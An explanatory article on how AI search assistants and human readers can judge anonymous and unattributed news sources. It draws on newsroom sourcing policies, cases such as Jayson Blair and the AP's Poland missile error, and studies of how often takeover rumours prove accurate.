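# How retrieval-augmented models should weigh anonymous and unattributed sources

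## What does it mean for a news source to be anonymous or unattributed?

Journalists get their information from people, organisations, documents and other news outlets, and most stories name these sources. An anonymous source is a person whose identity the reporter knows but leaves out of the published story, often because the person could lose their job for talking. An unattributed claim is a statement published with no indication of its source.

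Readers have long had to decide how far to trust anonymous and unattributed sources. Chatbots now make part of that decision for them when they search the web and write answers from what they find. In 2025, 7% of people who followed news online, and 15% of those under 25, got some of it from AI assistants, according to Reuters Institute figures in a European Broadcasting Union press release (EBU, 2025).

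### From question to cited answer

A language model learns from text that stops at some date, so on its own it has no information about later events. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies this missing information. Software first runs a search, and the model then writes its answer from the documents returned.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that before a user asks a question, indexing software strips web pages down to clean text, cuts the text into chunks, and keeps details such as date and author with it. The paper suggests chunks of 300 to 500 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

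Suppose a commuter then asks whether the (invented) Harwick railway line will close. The system turns the question into search queries. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT might turn a question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8 into "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and may send a narrower query after the first results come back. The search matches pages by exact words, by meaning, or both. A slower and more accurate program then re-ranks the results by relevance. The system removes duplicates and passes the best passages to the model, with the site, address and date of each. The model then drafts an answer with citations or, ideally, declines to answer if the evidence is too thin.

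A retrieval pipeline may retrieve only a small number of documents for a query. In the simpler pipeline in *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition* (2026), a model writes three versions of the query, and the pipeline retrieves up to ten documents for each. A re-ranking model then predicts "yes" or "no" for whether each document suits the query, and the probability of "yes" becomes the document's score. The answering model receives the highest-scoring documents, up to a limit of 5,000 words.

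A passage can be relevant without being well sourced. A rumour about the Harwick line is just as relevant to the commuter's question as an announcement from the transport ministry. The details supplied with each passage describe only the page, not how its writer got the information.

### One claim on its way to a reader

The Harwick claim begins in a Tuesday meeting, where the transport minister tells officials that she would like to close the line in March if the finance ministry agrees. A civil servant who was there phones a reporter that evening.

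The reporter hears only what the civil servant chooses to tell. The civil servant may oppose the closure, for example, and leave out the minister's doubts. But the reporter also learns things that nobody who gets the story later will know: the civil servant's name, job title and tone of voice, and the fact that the civil servant was in the room. Being in the room is the source's basis of knowledge, meaning how the source came to know what happened.

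The reporter and usually at least one editor know an anonymous source's name, according to the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports*. A San Francisco Chronicle policy archived in 2019 allowed exceptions in which the source withheld their identity from the editor, and the reporter and editor then had to decide whether to publish anyway. If they published, the editor and readers had to rely on the reporter's word about who the source was.

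The paper then decides how to describe the caller. "A civil servant who attended Tuesday's meeting" might give them away, so the paper prints "a person familiar with the plans". This protects the source but also hides from readers how the source knows. Associated Press rules archived in January 2009 forbade the news agency's staff to alter a source's description without consulting the reporter. The published sentence now reads: "The minister wants to close the Harwick line in March if the finance ministry agrees, according to a person familiar with the plans."

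Then another site rewrites the story under the headline "Harwick line to close in March". The rewrite omits the condition, the person familiar with the plans, and the name of the paper that spoke to them. A page like this one, which repeats another outlet's report without new reporting, is a repost, and a site made mostly of such pages is an aggregator. A more careful site might credit the paper with only a link, which Vincent counts as attribution in *Teaching Media Sourcing Literacy Through Annotations*. But software that reduces a page to plain text can remove the link, leaving no credit at all.

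Chunking can do similar damage to a well-sourced story by separating a claim from its attribution. The Associated Press' *When is it ok to use anonymous sources* calls for attribution in the same sentence as the first use of the information, but allows later paragraphs to omit it where the context makes the source perfectly clear. Someone reading from the top has that context, but a system that retrieves only one of those later paragraphs receives the claim without its source.

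The model can also drop attribution it received. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) collects examples from a study in which 22 public broadcasters checked answers to news questions. Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but the page it cited was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. Copilot also credited a climate researcher's claim to the German broadcaster ZDF, which had only reported it. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" above material that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies.

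The EBU found that 31% of the more than 3,000 answers in the study had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. The broadcasters checked the answers in June and July 2025, and the assistants have changed a good deal since.

So the commuter reads "The Harwick line will close in March," with a link to the aggregator. Even if the linked page supports that sentence, the model may have produced it from its training instead. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same questions with a helpful document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped pieces of its internal activity between the two runs to see which of them triggered a citation. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. Larger commercial models may behave differently,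 but their users can't tell from the answer.

A claim's provenance is the record of where it began and who passed it on. Here the civil servant, the meeting and the "if" all existed, but the reader doesn't know about any of them.

### What "no source given" can mean

The commuter sees an answer that names nobody. Very different situations can produce an answer like this. The main difference is who, if anyone, vouches for the statement. All the examples below are invented.

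| What is missing | Example | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| The name of an anonymous source | "The alarm failed, said a nurse who was on the ward and fears losing her job." | The reporter, usually an editor too, and through them the outlet |
| The identity of an unidentified source, which the publisher does not know either | "An account called dockside77 posted that the crane had fallen." | Nobody vouches for the fall; the outlet can vouch only that the post exists |
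| Individual names within a group | "They locked the gates early, several of the fans said." | The reporter, for having heard the fans |
| Any origin at all (an unattributed claim) | "The company lost €40 million last year." | The outlet, on its own authority |
| The writer's name (an unsigned article) | Under the byline "Staff": "The council has approved the bridge, Mayor Ana Ruiz said." | The outlet for the article, Ruiz for the statement |
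| The maker or supplier of a picture (an uncredited image) | A photograph of a flooded street, captioned "Lindholm, Sunday", with no credit | The outlet, for choosing the picture and caption; nobody the reader can see, for the place and date |
| The original's attribution, lost in a repost | Original: "The chairman will resign, two board members told the Ledger." Repost: "The chairman will resign." | The Ledger, though readers of the repost cannot know that |

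People call both the nurse and dockside77 "anonymous", but somebody can ring the nurse back. A reporter has checked, or could have checked, that she works on that ward, and an editor can ask how she knows. There may be no witness at all behind the name dockside77. The Associated Press allows anonymity for whistleblowers under strict conditions, but it bans quoting social media posts when nobody knows who the poster is.

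Vincent puts the fans in a separate category because they never asked anyone to hide their names. The reporter heard a crowd and didn't take names. Vincent also doesn't count "a ministry spokesperson said" as anonymous, since the ministry itself is the source and has to answer for the statement. A program that searched for missing personal names would wrongly group that spokesperson with the nurse.

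The bare statement about the €40 million is the hardest to interpret, because a lack of attribution can indicate either strong or weak sourcing. Associated Press standards require attribution for any disputable fact that the agency's staff did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. If staff follow this rule, a disputable statement with no attribution is one they vouch for themselves, which makes it stronger than a quotation. On an aggregator with no such rule, the same sentence may have come from anywhere.

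An unsigned article doesn't name its writer, but it may still name every source in it. A quote attributed to Mayor Ruiz, for example, is on the record even if the article has no byline. Readers should worry when an unsigned article also quotes an unnamed person, because then no identifiable person answers for the story. To prevent this, the Associated Press rules of 2009 required a reporter's byline on any story with anonymous sources.

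### Outlets, people and claims

"Is this reliable?" can be a question about an outlet, a person or a claim, and the answers often disagree.

An outlet's reliability is its record across everything it publishes, which can be of little help in judging a single story. A reliability score for The Washington Post, for example, would have been much the same in two famous cases recalled by VOA, the American international broadcaster. In the 1970s, the newspaper's reporting on the Watergate break-in helped unravel a White House cover-up. It drew on an unnamed man nicknamed "Deep Throat", who turned out to be a senior FBI executive. In 1981, Post reporter Janet Cooke won a Pulitzer Prize for an invented story about a child.

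A person's reliability depends on their honesty and on what they are in a position to know. The civil servant is a good witness to Tuesday's meeting but a poor one on what the finance ministry will decide. Readers can't look up an unnamed person's record, but a well-edited story still gives them some information about the source. Vincent has students record a source's name, title and "source justification" separately. The justification is whatever the writer includes to explain why the source belongs in the story. An anonymous source has no name to record and perhaps no title, but the story can still include a justification ("who attended the meeting"), which often shows how the source knows the information.

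A claim's reliability is the chance that it is true, given all the available evidence. It depends on the outlet, the person making the claim, and the claim itself. "The minister said she would like to close the line" and "the line will close in March" could come from the same civil servant in the same article, but much more has to happen for the second to be true.

Some claims are also more likely than others to be true before anyone reports them. If the ministry reviews 40 lines and closes two, the base rate of closure, or the share of reviewed lines that close, is 5%. A report that Harwick will close should raise that probability by an amount that depends on the report. A reader who starts from 50% instead of 5% will end up too confident that Harwick will close.

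Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model calls a hundred claims "80% likely", about 80 of them should prove true. Few chatbot answers contain percentages, but their wording also expresses confidence. "Will close" expresses much more confidence than "may close, according to one unnamed official". Yezza and colleagues list an over-confident tone among the ways assistants fail.

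### Believing too much and believing too little

The most discussed danger is the spread of errors. Starting in February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots neutral questions about claims it was checking, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most involved pictures or footage. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair cabin window. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its public site debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel and supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

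The same list contains a few mistakes in the other direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published its correction. Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. Yezza and colleagues record a related error in reasoning. Perplexity found no mention of Elon Musk making a Nazi salute in a Georgian broadcaster's coverage, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. An exclusive story from an unnamed source is especially vulnerable to this error because no other outlet has it on the first day.

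Tests built from false claims will mostly miss such failures. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, with questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is real evidence against gullibility, but a chatbot that rejected every claim would also have debunked all of these.

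A model that rejects all unnamed sources will leave some stories out of its answers, and this is easy to overlook because nobody sees what is missing. WLRN's *According To Anonymous Sources* (2018) points out that for major investigations, the alternative to unnamed sources is often no story at all. The Associated Press cites Watergate and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib as stories that such sources exposed. A model that ignored unnamed sources could have said little about either until much later.

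Suppose 80 of every 100 reports that rest on unnamed people are true. A model that repeats them all as fact spreads 20 falsehoods, while one that leaves them all out withholds 80 true reports. A third model could apply a blanket discount, lowering its belief in every such report by the same amount, and call each one "80% likely". It would be perfectly calibrated, but its readers still couldn't tell which 20 to doubt. Telling them apart requires details that vary between reports, such as whether the source was present at the events described.

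## What does a newsroom check before it quotes an unnamed person?

Before the newspaper in the Harwick example prints anything from the civil servant, its editors have to decide whether to trust someone their readers can't identify. Many newsrooms have written rules for this decision, and some publish them. The Associated Press (AP) has unusually detailed rules, which matter beyond the AP because other outlets run its stories.

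### The Associated Press conditions

The rules that the Associated Press (2024) sets for its staff allow material from an anonymous source only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is information, and not opinion or speculation. The civil servant can report that the minister wants to close the line. The AP would not print the civil servant's guess about what the finance ministry will do.
2. It is vital to the report. A plan to close a railway line qualifies, but a colourful detail about the minister's temper probably doesn't.
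3. The reporter cannot get it any other way. If the ministry would confirm the plan openly, the reporter has to use the ministry.
4. The source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. The civil servant was in the room. A colleague who only heard about the meeting over lunch would not qualify.
5. A news manager approves it before the reporter sends the story to the editing desk. The manager must know who the source is, check the material against the rules, and keep the name secret.

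Only a manager's approval involves a second person, so a careless or dishonest reporter could claim to have met all the other conditions.

The AP also routinely requires a second source when the first is anonymous, and editors should hold the story while the reporter looks for one. The second source has to be independent of the first. Someone else who sat through Tuesday's meeting would qualify, but someone who had only heard about it from the civil servant presumably would not. In rare cases one source is enough, when an authoritative figure provides information so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy. The editor has to judge who counts as authoritative and how much detail is enough.

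The AP also requires reporters to tell readers why a source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, what motive the source had for talking. Reporters who rely on documents must also explain, as far as possible, how they got them. No reporter may write that a person declined to comment while quoting that person anonymously elsewhere in the story.

When another outlet has the anonymous source, AP staff must first try to get the information on the record, or at least confirm it themselves. If they use the other outlet's material, they must credit that outlet and repeat its description of the source. The aggregator that rewrote the Harwick story didn't credit the original outlet or repeat its description of the source.

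### What the reporter and the source agree

The reporter and the source also have to agree on how the paper may use their conversation. Journalists have four common terms for these agreements. The definitions below follow the AP's, and the Harwick sentences are invented.

| Term | What the paper may publish | What readers might see |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The information, with the source's name | "The minister wants to close the line, said Jo Marsh, a deputy director." |
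| On background | The information, on terms agreed with the source, usually a description of their position | "The minister wants to close the line, said a civil servant who attended the meeting." |
| On deep background | The information, with no attribution at all | "The minister wants to close the line." |
| Off the record | Nothing, though the reporter may seek the same information from someone else | No story, unless another source confirms it |

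When a source speaks on deep background, the story may not mention the source at all. Readers see a flat statement, just as they would if the reporter had witnessed the event. So an unattributed claim in a carefully edited newspaper may still come from an anonymous source, and neither a reader nor a program can tell from the sentence alone.

Even experienced journalists disagree about what "off the record" and "deep background" mean, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices*, which advises reporters to describe the agreement in plain language instead. The AP tells its reporters to settle the conditions before the interview starts, and to try again at the end to move some of the information onto the record.

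A source quoted as "a White House official" might be a whistleblower or someone from the press office. McBride (2025), in *Is NPR using more anonymous sources in the Trump II era?*, describes how the White House often confirms other newsrooms' reports to the American radio network NPR "on background". McBride is NPR's public editor, who answers complaints from its audience. The network's chief Washington editor also told her about "authorized leaks", in which politicians release a plan anonymously to see how the public reacts.

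### How other newsrooms' rules differ

NPR, Reuters, the BBC and The New York Times differ most over who must approve an anonymous source and when a single anonymous source is enough. NPR's rules are in *Who said that?*, a 2025 explainer by Ashford-Grooms, and those of the news agency Reuters are in its *Standards & Values*. The BBC's are in *Section 3*, the accuracy section of its 2025 editorial guidelines. The New York Times rules come from a newsroom memo that the journalism institute Poynter (2016) printed in full, and the Times may have revised them since.

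| Newsroom | Who approves | When one unnamed source is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | A news manager who knows the source's name | Rarely: an authoritative figure with very detailed information |
| NPR | Specific senior editors | No fixed number in Ashford-Grooms' account |
| Reuters | A special authorisation procedure for single-source stories | Exceptionally: a trusted source with direct knowledge |
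| BBC | For serious allegations, the director of editorial policy and the programme lawyers consider the proposal | Reluctantly, and only after that referral if the allegation is serious |
| New York Times (2016) | One of three top editors if the main news rests on unnamed sources; otherwise a department head or deputy | No fixed number, but ideally there is corroboration or first-hand knowledge |

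The BBC checks anonymous sources most closely when they make serious allegations. Its lawyers and director of editorial policy consider whether the story is of significant public interest, whether the source has proven credible and could know enough about the events, and whether reporters have asked the accused for a response. If the source won't let a senior editor know their identity, the BBC may drop the material. The BBC also tells its journalists to make clear that the allegation comes from the source and not from the BBC.

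NPR's editors ask whether sources are who they say they are and could know what they say they know. They also ask whether the source's "information or perspective" is important, so they can accept a perspective that the AP would reject. For example, NPR grants anonymity to people describing a sexual assault or a difficult medical procedure when being named would expose them to stigma.

Reuters tells its reporters to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. It also forbids them to write "sources" when they have only one, so the plural in a Reuters story should mean at least two people. In an older handbook, Reuters (2015) called anonymous sources "the weakest sources" and a named source "always preferable", but it now considers a named source preferable "in most circumstances".

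In the Times memo, Dean Baquet, then the executive editor, and two colleagues restricted direct quotations from anonymous sources to rare cases. They reasoned that anyone who demands anonymity gives up the chance to have their speculation printed. They expected the extra approvals to slow stories down, wrote that this was partly intentional, and were prepared to lose an occasional scoop.

Some newspapers have banned anonymous sources altogether. Newswatch's *Many newspapers never permit use of anonymous sources* (2005) reports a survey of American dailies in which editors at 103 of the 419 papers that replied said they never allowed anonymous sources. Nearly all of these papers served small or mid-sized markets, where reporters probably have less need of officials who are afraid to be named. Many of the papers may have changed their policy or closed since then.

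The Denver Post has a narrower ban today, which denies anonymity to government spokespeople, according to *EschewAnon* (2025), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review. When the US immigration agency ICE sent out statements from a spokesman who didn't want to be named, the Post declined those terms, and he said he would stop giving it information. The Post explained this to its readers in a story about deportations. Readers lose little from this kind of ban, because a spokesman giving the official line is rarely in danger. In the same week, according to the column, the New York Times let a Department of Homeland Security spokeswoman go unnamed and didn't explain why.

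### What readers learn from a description

The AP bans wording such as "The talks have collapsed, a source said." The source could be a negotiator, a negotiator's driver or a lobbyist repeating gossip.

Attributing a claim to "an official directly involved in the talks" rules out most of the people who could be called "a source". The official took part, so they have first-hand knowledge of at least some of what happened. They hold an official position, so they may have a job to lose and a side to favour. The outlet would also have to issue a correction if the "official" turned out to be a lobbyist. Readers still don't know which side the official is on or what the official left out, but they can reasonably give the claim more weight than one from "a source". The News Literacy Project gives similar advice.

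The San Francisco Chronicle's *Anonymous Sources Policy* asks writers to indicate an unnamed source's expertise and how close the source was to the original information. It calls the description "informed source" meaningless, because the newspaper presumably wouldn't use a source who wasn't informed.

A source's reason for anonymity also doesn't show how the source knows the information, though the two are easy to confuse. Ashford-Grooms gives the example of "a senior State Department official" who spoke anonymously "because he was not authorized to speak to the media". Neither the official's rank nor his reason for anonymity shows whether he read a cable, attended a meeting or heard the information secondhand.

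A vague description of a source can mislead readers even when the report is accurate. In April 2025 NPR, citing an anonymous source, reported that President Trump was looking to replace Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. Six months later Hegseth still had the job. An NPR editor told McBride that the network stood by its report because the White House had been looking at possible replacements. McBride found this reasonable but thought NPR should update the story. She argued that if the source had been named, readers could have worked out how close the source was to Trump, and so how close Hegseth was to being fired.

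### How common the practice is

The longest count, a study by Matt Duffy and Ann Williams reported by Poynter (2011), covers front-page stories in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1958 to 2008. They examined stories on 14 sample days, looking at one year in each decade. About 25% of the stories used unnamed sources in 1958, almost half did in 1978, after Watergate, and about 25% did in 2008.

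Reporters got better at describing these sources over the period. In 1958, 34% of the stories with unnamed sources used labels as vague as "reliable sources", compared with under 3% in 2008. Reporters also explained more often why a source was anonymous, but even in 2008 only about a quarter of the stories did so. The study covered only the front pages of two papers with large Washington staffs. Andy Alexander, a former ombudsman of the Post, found that its unwarranted uses of anonymity were often on the inside pages.

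A few months after the 2016 memo, the Times's standards editor, Phil Corbett, said the paper's use of anonymous sources had fallen further, by around 30%, according to IJNet's *What every journalist should know about anonymous sources*.

The evidence for 2025 is much thinner. McBride searched NPR's archive for phrases such as "not authorized to speak publicly" and saw no obvious increase in their use in coverage of the White House or Congress. Other NPR teams were using more anonymous sources, mainly people who feared retaliation. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Journalists warn of silenced sources* describes a similar change at the health news site Stat. A reporter there who covers the Food and Drug Administration said more officials wanted to talk to her, but often only anonymously, because they feared being fired. Stat now relies more on confidential sources and requires several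 of them to corroborate information. These are journalists' impressions of their own newsrooms, so they can't show how far the practice has grown across the press.

The legal risk to sources also rose in April 2025, when the US Justice Department reversed a policy that had protected reporters from prosecutors seeking to seize their records or make them name their sources, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New DOJ policy on journalists and sources fuels Trump's lies*.

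Several outlets have loosened their naming rules for immigrants, according to CJR's *How News Publications Are Changing to Protect Immigrant Sources* (2025). The Miami Herald relaxed its policy for people describing their own experience. El Tímpano, a small newsroom in California, now uses a first name and last initial, and sometimes a pseudonym, for people who are not public figures or experts. Documented, in New York, still avoids pseudonyms, and NPR bans them.

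Many of these people are talking about their own lives, so it is usually clear how they know what they say. But software could easily misclassify them. In a story about a woman who lost her job over a social media post, NPR called her "Alexandra", her middle name. A program that sorted sources into named and unnamed might well count her as named, and it would have even more trouble with a pseudonym.

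### Jayson Blair's invented sources

Jayson Blair, a reporter at The New York Times, resigned in May 2003. The paper disclosed that he had filed at least three dozen plagiarised or fabricated stories in about seven months (PBS, 2003). Some were about the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. WORLD's *Shrinking Times* describes a front-page exclusive about the sniper suspect that was based on purported interviews with five unidentified law-enforcement sources.

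Blair's editors approved his stories without anyone having checked his unnamed sources. *Important if True* (Rosen, 2003) recounts that the editors never asked who the sources were, even after officials on the case disputed his information. The national editor also hadn't heard about Blair's poor record at the paper, according to the American Journalism Review.

A two-source rule would not have stopped Blair, because he could have invented a second source. An editor might have stopped him by asking for his sources' names and calling one of them. John Temple, editor of the Rocky Mountain News in Denver, called the Times to ask about its policy on anonymous sources, and a spokeswoman told him that it essentially didn't have one. Soon afterwards, the Times began requiring at least one editor to know the identity of each anonymous source.

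The false stories also went to other newspapers that bought Times copy. The Sarasota Herald-Tribune in Florida didn't run some of Blair's sniper stories because they didn't meet its strict sourcing policy. Other editors felt they had little choice but to trust the Times. Temple became more selective after his call, and the next day he turned down a Times story, attributed only to "officials", that American troops in Iraq would shoot looters on sight. Named officials denied it in other outlets the following day.

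### The missile that AP said was Russian

On November 15, 2022, a missile killed two people in Poland, a NATO member, on a day when Russia was bombarding neighbouring Ukraine. A Russian attack on Poland could have drawn NATO into the war. The Associated Press had strict rules on anonymous sources at the time, and the source for its story about the strike was real.

Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs what followed from messages in the AP's internal chat:

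- At 1:32 pm Eastern time, the national security reporter James LaPorta wrote that a senior US intelligence official had told him Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. He described the official as "vetted by Ron Nixon", an AP vice president. Nixon had approved the same source in the past but knew nothing about this tip.
- Lisa Leff, an editor on the European desk, asked whether the AP could send an alert or needed another source. LaPorta replied that the decision was above his pay grade. He was at a doctor's appointment and had passed on all he knew.
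- Zeina Karam, the deputy European news editor, decided to publish, believing that Nixon had vetted the source. The alert went out at 1:41 pm.

Before the alert went out, another editor wrote that she couldn't imagine a US intelligence official being wrong about this, according to messages quoted by the commentator Johnstone (2022).

The AP corrected the story the next day. The missile was Russian-made, but Ukraine had most likely fired it in defence against the Russian attack. The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland* points out that many other outlets had held back from blaming anyone.

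No manager had approved the source for the AP's story on the Poland missile strike, and the AP had no second source. Bauder (2022) reports in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* that the first version also didn't explain why the official was anonymous. The exception for a single authoritative source shouldn't have applied, because although a senior intelligence official may be authoritative, LaPorta's tip contained very little detail.

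The AP fired LaPorta and told Bauder that it had taken other disciplinary action, without giving details. Semafor's account makes the blame look more widely shared, because LaPorta never said that Nixon had approved this particular tip, and an editor chose to publish.

Semafor also suggests that the official may have accurately described what senior officials believed in the first minutes after the explosion. If so, the source was honest and well placed to know what the government thought, but the government didn't yet know who had fired the missile. A second official at the same agency might have confirmed the same mistake.

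### What a published rule is worth to a reader

Newsrooms often break their own rules. Columbia University journalism students found that The New York Times had not followed its guidelines in four out of five cases of anonymous sourcing, according to Clark Hoyt, then the paper's public editor. Hoyt criticised one story in which the paper granted a woman anonymity to call the lobby of a New York apartment building "a den of hell", because she feared offending her hostess. In a memo published in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources* (2010), Corbett wrote that editors had agreed "yet again, that we often stray from our own guidelines".

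Readers can check some of the rules themselves, such as whether a story describes its source, gives a reason for the anonymity and mentions more than one person. Anyone who knew the AP's rules could have noticed that the Poland alert gave no reason. But readers can't see whether an editor knew the source's name or whether the reporter tried to get the information on the record. A Times subscriber in 2002 couldn't tell that Blair's editors had never asked about his five sources.

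A published rule is therefore some evidence that checks took place, but not proof. If an outlet requires an editor to know every source's name, a reporter who invents a source has to deceive the editor or find an editor who skips the check. Without such a rule, the reporter doesn't have to do either. The rule also covers only the newsroom that dealt with the source. An aggregator that copies an AP story hasn't repeated any of the AP's checks, and the AP's rules don't cover any changes the aggregator makes.

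A newsroom without a published rule may still check its anonymous sources. Until 2003, the Knoxville News-Sentinel in Tennessee had a strict policy on them that it passed on only by word of mouth. Editors at the far more famous New York Times, meanwhile, weren't asking the reporter Jayson Blair for the names of his anonymous sources.

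## How often do anonymously sourced reports turn out to be true?

To measure how often anonymously sourced reports are true, researchers need many such reports whose outcomes anyone can look up. Newspaper rumours of company takeovers are suitable because any bid that follows is public. In the most detailed study, about a third of these rumours led to a bid within a year. Workplace complaints and leaks from central banks provide some further evidence, though each involves a different measure of accuracy.

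### A third of takeover rumours

Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, searched a news database for takeover rumours published between 2000 and 2011. They started with publications that included the 33 largest US newspapers, and looked for articles that combined a word such as "merger" or "bid" with one such as "rumor", "speculation" or "talks". When an article credited another outlet, they traced the story back to an article that credited no other outlet. This left 501 rumours about 354 companies. The press published 2,142 articles about these rumours, but Ahern and Sosyura counted each rumour once and judged it by the first article.

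They called a rumour accurate if somebody made a public bid for the company within a year, whether or not the sale went through. By this test, 167 of the 501 rumours were accurate. Stricter tests give much lower figures:

| What had to follow the rumour | Share of the 501 rumours |
|---|---|
| A bid for the company within a year | 33.3% |
| A bid within six months | 27.5% |
| A bid within one month | 15.8% |
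| A bid from the bidder that the article had named | 15% |
| A bid from the named bidder within one month | 8.4% |

The figures for named bidders are low partly because many articles didn't name one.

In 92% of the first articles, the reporter didn't identify a specific source for the rumour. The other 8% cited a stock analyst, a fund manager, an executive at one of the companies or someone similar. But the 92% includes both anonymous sources, such as a banker working on the deal who talks to a reporter in confidence, and unattributed claims, such as trading-floor gossip with no source.

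Of the first articles, 51% reported only speculation that a company might be a takeover target, while 27% reported that the companies were in talks. Ahern and Sosyura give an older example of such speculation, a 1993 front-page story in the Seattle Times that asked whether General Electric could buy Boeing. The newspaper said the idea had been "percolating in certain corners of Wall Street" and that GE's chairman "appears to covet Boeing", although he hadn't said so. GE never made a bid.

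So 33% is not the success rate for reports citing "people familiar with the talks". Well-placed anonymous sources may have been right much more often, and market gossip much less often.

### Which rumours came true

The text of the first article helped predict whether a bid would follow. Ahern and Sosyura estimated how much each feature of an article changed the odds of a bid, with the other features held constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a one-in-three chance means odds of 1 to 2. Doubling these odds gives 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. The table below converts their estimates into odds and applies each one to a rumour that would otherwise have a one-in-three chance of coming true.

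| Feature of the first article | Odds multiplied by about | A 33% chance becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| It reports that the companies are in talks, and not just speculation | 3.7 | 65% |
| The target company confirms the rumour instead of declining to comment | 3.4 | 63% |
| It reports preliminary talks, and not just speculation | 2.1 | 51% |
| It states a price | 1.9 | 49% |
| It names one more possible bidder | 1.1 | 36% |
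| It has one more hedging word in every hundred | 0.4 | 18% |

The hedging words came from a standard list used in finance research, which includes "maybe", "perhaps", "apparently" and "suggests". Reporters seem to have known when their material was weak and hedged accordingly. A repost that changes "may be considering a bid" to "to bid" therefore removes one of the better signs that the rumour is doubtful.

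A price or a bidder's name is also hard to know without some access to the negotiations. In these data, articles that gave a price were right more often, although a liar can invent one. Ahern and Sosyura estimated all of these effects from the same 372 rumours, so the clues would probably work less well on new rumours.

Rumours in headlines were no more accurate than rumours further down the article. The target company denied the rumour in about 4% of cases. Denied rumours seemed less likely to come true, but there were too few to be sure.

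In a larger study, *Rumor rationales*, Betton, Davis and Walker (2018) sorted 2,074 first-published takeover rumours by the justification each article gave for expecting a takeover. Most of the rumours were inaccurate, but the type of justification helped to predict which companies would receive a bid. Informative rumours also had clearly different results from speculative ones. To take an invented example, "the two boards met on Monday" is informative, while "the shares look cheap enough to attract a buyer" is speculative. Neither sentence names a source, so a rule that checked only for named sources would treat them alike.

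Khadivar, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting takeover rumor accuracy with machine learning*, trained several kinds of model to predict which of 2,074 rumour articles from 2002 to 2011 would prove accurate. The two best predictors were how informative the article was and how the share price moved around the day of publication. This is limited confirmation, because the two studies share an author and probably use the same articles.

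Rumours about famous companies were less reliable. About 16% of the targets in the rumours Ahern and Sosyura studied owned one of the world's most valuable brands, compared with under 1% of actual merger targets. The odds of a bid were 1.65 times as high for rumoured targets without such a brand as for those with one. Ahern and Sosyura argue that newspapers accept weaker rumours when the company's name will attract readers. If they are right, the anonymous reports that people search for most may be among the least accurate, at least in business news.

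### Outlets and reporters

The newspapers with the most rumours had broadly similar records, and the extreme results came from outlets with very few:

| Outlet | Rumours it reported first | Followed by a bid within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 158 | 39% |
| Dow Jones News Service | 67 | 39% |
| New York Times | 38 | 29% |
| Reuters | 26 | 19% |
| New York Post | 24 | 38% |
| Bloomberg | 10 | 80% |
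| Financial Times | 8 | 63% |
| Los Angeles Times | 6 | 17% |

Bloomberg was right about eight of its ten rumours, though much of that could be luck. Reuters, which now has strict rules on anonymous sources, was right about five of 26, while the New York Post, a tabloid, was right about nine of 24. That gap could also be chance, and Reuters may have published more items that openly repeated market talk. Even so, an outlet's reputation would have been a poor guide here. Ahern and Sosyura found no link between accuracy and a newspaper's age, circulation or type of ownership.

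Individual reporters differed more. Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal was right about 15 of his 24 rumours, or 63%, while Robert Frank of the same newspaper was right about three of 13, or 23%. A single reliability score for the Journal would have hidden this difference. Older reporters and those with a journalism degree were more accurate. Reporters who specialised in the target's industry had about 1.8 times the odds of being right, although the evidence for this is weaker. The prestige of a reporter's university made no difference.

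Some of this information is hard for readers to use. They can see a byline but usually can't see the reporter's degree or past accuracy, and 17% of the first articles had no byline.

Investors, who had money at stake, judged the rumours only moderately well. On the day of publication, the target's shares rose by 6.9% more than the market if the rumour later came true, and by 3.0% more if it didn't. Chou, Tian and Yin (2015), in *Takeover Rumors*, found no reliable difference between the two groups on the day of publication or the day after, but did find one in the weeks before publication. In Ahern and Sosyura's data, shares also rose about two percentage points more when the article identified no source, although these rumours were not reliably more accurate. Perhaps investors took secrecy as a sign of inside knowledge.

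### Why the rate could be higher or lower

The 33% figure counts a true report of talks as false if no bid follows. Suppose an anonymous banker correctly tells a newspaper that two companies are negotiating, but the companies then fail to agree on a price. The newspaper's report was true, but the rumour counts as inaccurate. By the same method, the Harwick story would count as inaccurate if the finance ministry refused to close the line.

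Ahern and Sosyura defend their definition by arguing that readers care whether a merger happens, not whether somebody discussed one. They also checked whether bids for famous companies collapse more often, since this could explain why rumours about these companies look so inaccurate, and found that they don't. This result supports their comparison between famous and obscure companies, but it can't show how many of the 334 "inaccurate" rumours described real talks.

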